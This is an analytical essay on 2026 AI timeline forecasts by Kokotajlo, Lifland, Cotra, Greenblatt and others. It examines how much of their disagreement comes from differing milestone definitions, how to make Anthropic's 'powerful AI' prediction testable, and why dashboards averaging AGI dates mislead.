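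Comparing forecasts made even a few months apart can be misleading. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research about a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He wrote for Redwood Research that by March he had nearly doubled that estimate. Anyone who compared his January figure with a like-minded forecaster's March figure would have wrongly concluded that the two strongly disagreed.

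### Four forecasters in the spring of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland all published forecasts that spring, close enough in time that news that came out in between can't account for much of their disagreement. The table gives their medians.

| Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Cotra | Greenblatt | Earliest to latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Somewhat before mid-2030 | 2 years |
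| AI research parity | – | – | Early 2030 | Early 2031 | 1 year |
| TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | – | Second half of 2034 | About 5 years |
| Parity in physical production | – | – | Mid-2032 | Late 2034, including war | Nearly 2.5 years |

Some of these dates are approximate. The AI Futures Project reported in April that its TED-AI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier since January, and the table applies that shift to the January dates. Greenblatt said his forecasts were close to Lifland's, a little earlier for AC and later for TED-AI.

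Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts for research parity were only a year apart, and their definitions are nearly the same. Greenblatt applies Cotra's test to the leading AI company and defines its people as everyone there who can program or has done machine learning research.

Their production milestones differ more. Greenblatt's also covers winning wars, which brings in strategy, tactics, logistics and cyberattacks. If AIs have to reach parity in both production and war, his median for production alone can't be later than late 2034 and may well be earlier, so he and Cotra may be less than two and a half years apart. But he also allows a short period for people to adapt existing robots and factories, which makes his milestone a little easier. Greenblatt would have to give a date for Cotra's version to establish the net effect.

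Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition of AC and the same model, but their median forecasts were two years apart. Lifland traced the difference by starting with Kokotajlo's settings, which put AC in June 2028, and replacing them with his own one at a time. His longer doubling time for coding time horizons, 4.5 months instead of 4, moved AC to October 2028. His much higher estimate of the time horizon an AC needs then moved it to December 2029.

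So only four of those 18 months came from a disagreement about how fast AI was improving. The other 14 came from a disagreement about how good AI has to be before it counts as an AC. (The split would be somewhat different if Lifland had made the changes in the opposite order, because a slower doubling time matters more when more doublings remain.)

Lifland gave two main reasons for the 14 months. Kokotajlo thought an AC could be less reliable, and he thought the tasks it must do were shorter, partly because the two count time differently when many people work in parallel. If a hundred engineers spend a year on a project, one forecaster might call it a one-year task and another a hundred-year task. Even people who work together on a single written definition can therefore be forecasting somewhat different events. Evidence could settle how reliable AIs must be before a company could manage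 without engineers, but how to count the engineers' time is a matter of convention that the two should agree on before they compare dates.

Probabilities for a single date can show a disagreement more clearly than medians. Greenblatt gave a 26% chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, about half the 50% that Kokotajlo gave for a similar milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), by the same date. But Kokotajlo's figure is from August, and he had become more bullish since the spring, so their forecasts were probably closer when Greenblatt published his.

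### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

People who follow AI forecasts often suspect that the experts disagree mostly about definitions, and there is a good case for this. Cotra warned that a new definition can double or triple a short timeline, and the 2023 survey's median forecasts for automating all tasks and all jobs were 69 years apart.

Company leaders provide an even clearer example. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model qualifies as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Seven weeks later, Hassabis said AGI was still two to three years away. The two could disagree about this even if they agreed about everything Astra can and can't do. In a press briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing"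 and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is too vague for any experiment to show that he was wrong about Astra.

The spring forecasts allow a rough measurement. Suppose a newspaper compares Cotra's date for research parity, early 2030, with Greenblatt's for production parity, late 2034, and reports that the two are nearly five years apart. We can try to divide that difference between the people and the milestones in two ways:

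- Change the person first. Going from Cotra's research date to Greenblatt's adds one year, and going from his research date to his production date adds three and three-quarters. On this count, about four-fifths of the difference is due to the milestones.
- Change the milestone first. Going from Cotra's research date to Cotra's production date adds nearly two and a half years, and going from there to Greenblatt's production date adds about the same again. On this count, the milestones account for only half.

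Both calculations are correct. They give different answers because Cotra and Greenblatt also disagree about how far apart the two milestones are, and that disagreement can be counted as a difference between the people or between the milestones. The share of the disagreement that comes from definitions therefore has no single value, even for two people and two milestones with published dates. In this case it is between half and four-fifths, or slightly more if including war makes Greenblatt's production date later.

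But other disagreements are just as large after the definitions match. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same description of TED-AI, yet their medians were four years apart. Counted from April 2026, Kokotajlo expected to wait a little over three years and Lifland a little over seven, which is more than twice as long. That difference is as large as the effect Cotra warned about. Greenblatt's median is about a year later than Lifland's, but he uses a stricter definition, so we can't tell whether he was more sceptical.

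Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians differed by two years for AC and four years for TED-AI. The additional two years come from what they expect after coding has been automated, when Kokotajlo thinks AIs will get better at choosing experiments much faster than Lifland expects. Kokotajlo's medians for the two milestones were about one year apart, and Lifland's were about three. Matching the definitions made this disagreement easier to find but didn't remove it. Comparing only their AC dates would have missed half of the four-year gap.

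For milestones that depend on physical work, people can disagree by decades about the same event. Cotra's median forecast for self-sufficient AI was under 10 years, while Timothy B. Lee's was 50, and agreeing on a definition would not close that gap. Disagreements are mostly definitional in headlines about AGI and in forecasts for software over the next few years.

### Making a vague prediction testable

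In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei has called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Nobody can check this forecast as stated, so in a Redwood Research post in autumn 2025, Greenblatt tried to turn it into one that events could prove wrong.

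He started with what such an AI could do, and settled on three abilities:

- It could do virtually all AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research work that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory.
- It could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter of such work in America at once.

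He then interpreted "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but allowed until the start of July. If AIs obviously couldn't do any of these things by then, he would consider the prediction false. He thought AI research would be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people at AI companies, because the companies will try to automate their own research as soon as they can. Other employers may take longer to adopt an AI that could already do the work.

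Anthropic also hadn't given a probability. In one place the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI by then, and in another only that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed the company meant about 50%. If that is right, one failed forecast would be only mild evidence of bad judgement, since predictions made with 50% confidence should be wrong half the time.

Greenblatt put the probability of the same abilities by the same date at about 6%, compared with 50% in his reading of Anthropic's forecast. Because he had matched the definitions, vague language explains almost none of the gap. This comparison depends on him having read Anthropic correctly, and he invited corrections.

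Waiting until July 2027 to see who was right would leave little time to act on the answer, so Greenblatt worked out what Anthropic should expect to see before then. He took the *AI 2027* timeline from late 2025 onwards and compressed it to 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027.

| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would require |
| --- | --- |
| June 2026 | AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast |
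| September 2026 | AI makes research engineers about five times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected a factor of only about 1.75 by December 2026.

These checkpoints are much better than "early 2027", but people can still argue about whether Anthropic has met them. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their coding speed-up at a factor of about four, which would meet the June checkpoint, but Kokotajlo's median estimate in August was only two. Lifland and colleagues also report Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour. The later checkpoints look harder to meet. Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development work in August, so AI would have needed to improve enormously to do virtually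 all research engineering by December.

Greenblatt's 6% is over a year old, and he has become much more bullish since, so it shouldn't be quoted as his current view. According to a prediction he wrote in advance, if June 2026 had clearly gone as the table requires, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%, with a median at the start of 2031.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast doesn't imply that Anthropic will be right, either. Greenblatt placed powerful AI halfway between a SAR and an AI that can do any remote job. Anthropic's prediction therefore requires AI to reach a harder milestone than a SAR by mid-2027, while the project expects a SAR sometime that year.

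### Does Hassabis disagree with the AI Futures Project?

Hassabis's latest AGI date and the AI Futures Project's SAR date appeared less than three weeks apart, so news in between should have little effect on the comparison. Hassabis had been moving his date closer all year. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it would take three to five years, and in October two to three. Kanchwala notes that other outlets report different earlier figures.

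Hassabis's AGI is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on knowledge from before 1912 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A SAR only has to be able to do AI research. Someone could consistently expect a SAR in late 2027 and AGI in late 2028, so the two headline dates don't conflict.

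TED-AI is closer to what Hassabis means by AGI. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Hassabis gave no probabilities, but his range starts in October 2028, which suggests he thinks AGI probably won't arrive before 2028. If TED-AI and his AGI are equally hard to achieve, he disagrees with any forecaster who gave 65%, but one who gave 35% could have a median in late 2028 or 2029 and agree with him completely.

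The two milestones may not be equally hard. An AI could be better than every living physicist at the work physicists do today and still fail to rediscover general relativity, which took Einstein years. If Hassabis requires an AI to be capable of that discovery, even a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is compatible with his dates. The forecasts may also assume different conditions. The project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If Hassabis was allowing for one, his date without it would be earlier and closer to the project's.

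Asking each side about the other's milestone would largely settle how much they disagree. Hassabis could say how likely a SAR is to arrive by the end of 2027, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues could say when they expect an AI to pass the Einstein Test. If Hassabis answered 10%, he and the project would disagree sharply about AI research, even though their published dates are compatible.

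### Averaging dates for different milestones

Websites that collect AI forecasts have to decide which ones belong together. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily list of news about forecasts, links Hassabis's October statement to Metaculus' question on "weakly general" AI, a much easier milestone. His date is at best an upper limit on when he expects that question to resolve. In 2025 he gave a range of five to ten years, which meant 2030 to 2035. His new dates are earlier than that, but the same entry describes them as consistent with the near end of the range.

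AI Forecast Ledger at least keeps the forecasts separate. A dashboard that averages them into a single "AGI date" produces a date that doesn't correspond to any milestone. In October 2025, for example, the Metaculus medians were August 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for the harder question. Their average is September 2030, but no event in 2030 could show that date to be right or wrong.

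The average can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose an AI passes the easier test in August 2027, as forecast. Metaculus would close that question, the dashboard would drop it, and the "AGI date" would jump from 2030 to 2033, even though AI had just reached a milestone.

The average can also move when nobody has changed their mind. A dashboard might have started in the spring by averaging Kokotajlo's date for AC, Greenblatt's for research parity and Cotra's for production parity, which gives late 2030. If Greenblatt then gives an interview about factories and the site replaces his research-parity date with his production-parity date, the average moves to around the end of 2031. A chart of such averages over several years would partly reflect which milestones people were discussing at the time.

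Averaging probabilities instead of dates makes it possible to include people who think a milestone may never arrive, but it doesn't solve the problem of mixed definitions. An average of 40% by 2030 is the chance that a milestone picked at random from the dashboard's list will have arrived by then, which few readers want to know. The dashboard should have one line for each milestone and average only forecasts that share a definition and the same assumptions about slowdowns. That leaves fewer forecasts in each average, but readers can tell what each line means.

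### What does translation cost?

Asking forecasters about each other's milestones makes their answers comparable, but it can produce dates they have hardly thought about. Even Greenblatt, who had thought about these milestones a great deal, changed his answers quickly. In the spring he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but after looking at his numbers more closely, he decided he was near Lifland on both AC and TED-AI. In the same period, his date for a roughly 25% chance of full automation of AI research moved from mid-2028 to around the end of 2028.

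A shift of half a year is large compared with some of the disagreements in this field. Suppose Cotra's and Greenblatt's dates for research parity could each easily move by six months after another week's thought, and that these movements are unrelated. The difference between the dates could then easily move by about eight and a half months (the square root of 6² + 6²), so the one-year gap between them is weak evidence that they disagree. The four-year gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland on TED-AI is far too large to explain this way.

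Greenblatt says he gives precise numbers because rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would probably make his forecasts a little worse, even though he would probably change them a lot after more thought. Precise forecasts may be slightly more accurate on average than rounded ones and still be far off.

This defence works for numbers that a forecaster chose directly, but less well for numbers that other people calculate from them. For example, Lifland's spring median for TED-AI comes from subtracting "about 1.5 years" from a January date, so "about mid-2033" could be wrong by several months even if Lifland's view was stable. Converting it into a date for AGI as Hassabis defines it would also require guessing how much harder the Einstein Test is, and that guess could easily be wrong by years. Anyone who publishes a translated date should round it to the nearest year or so and print the forecaster's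 original date and definition beside it.
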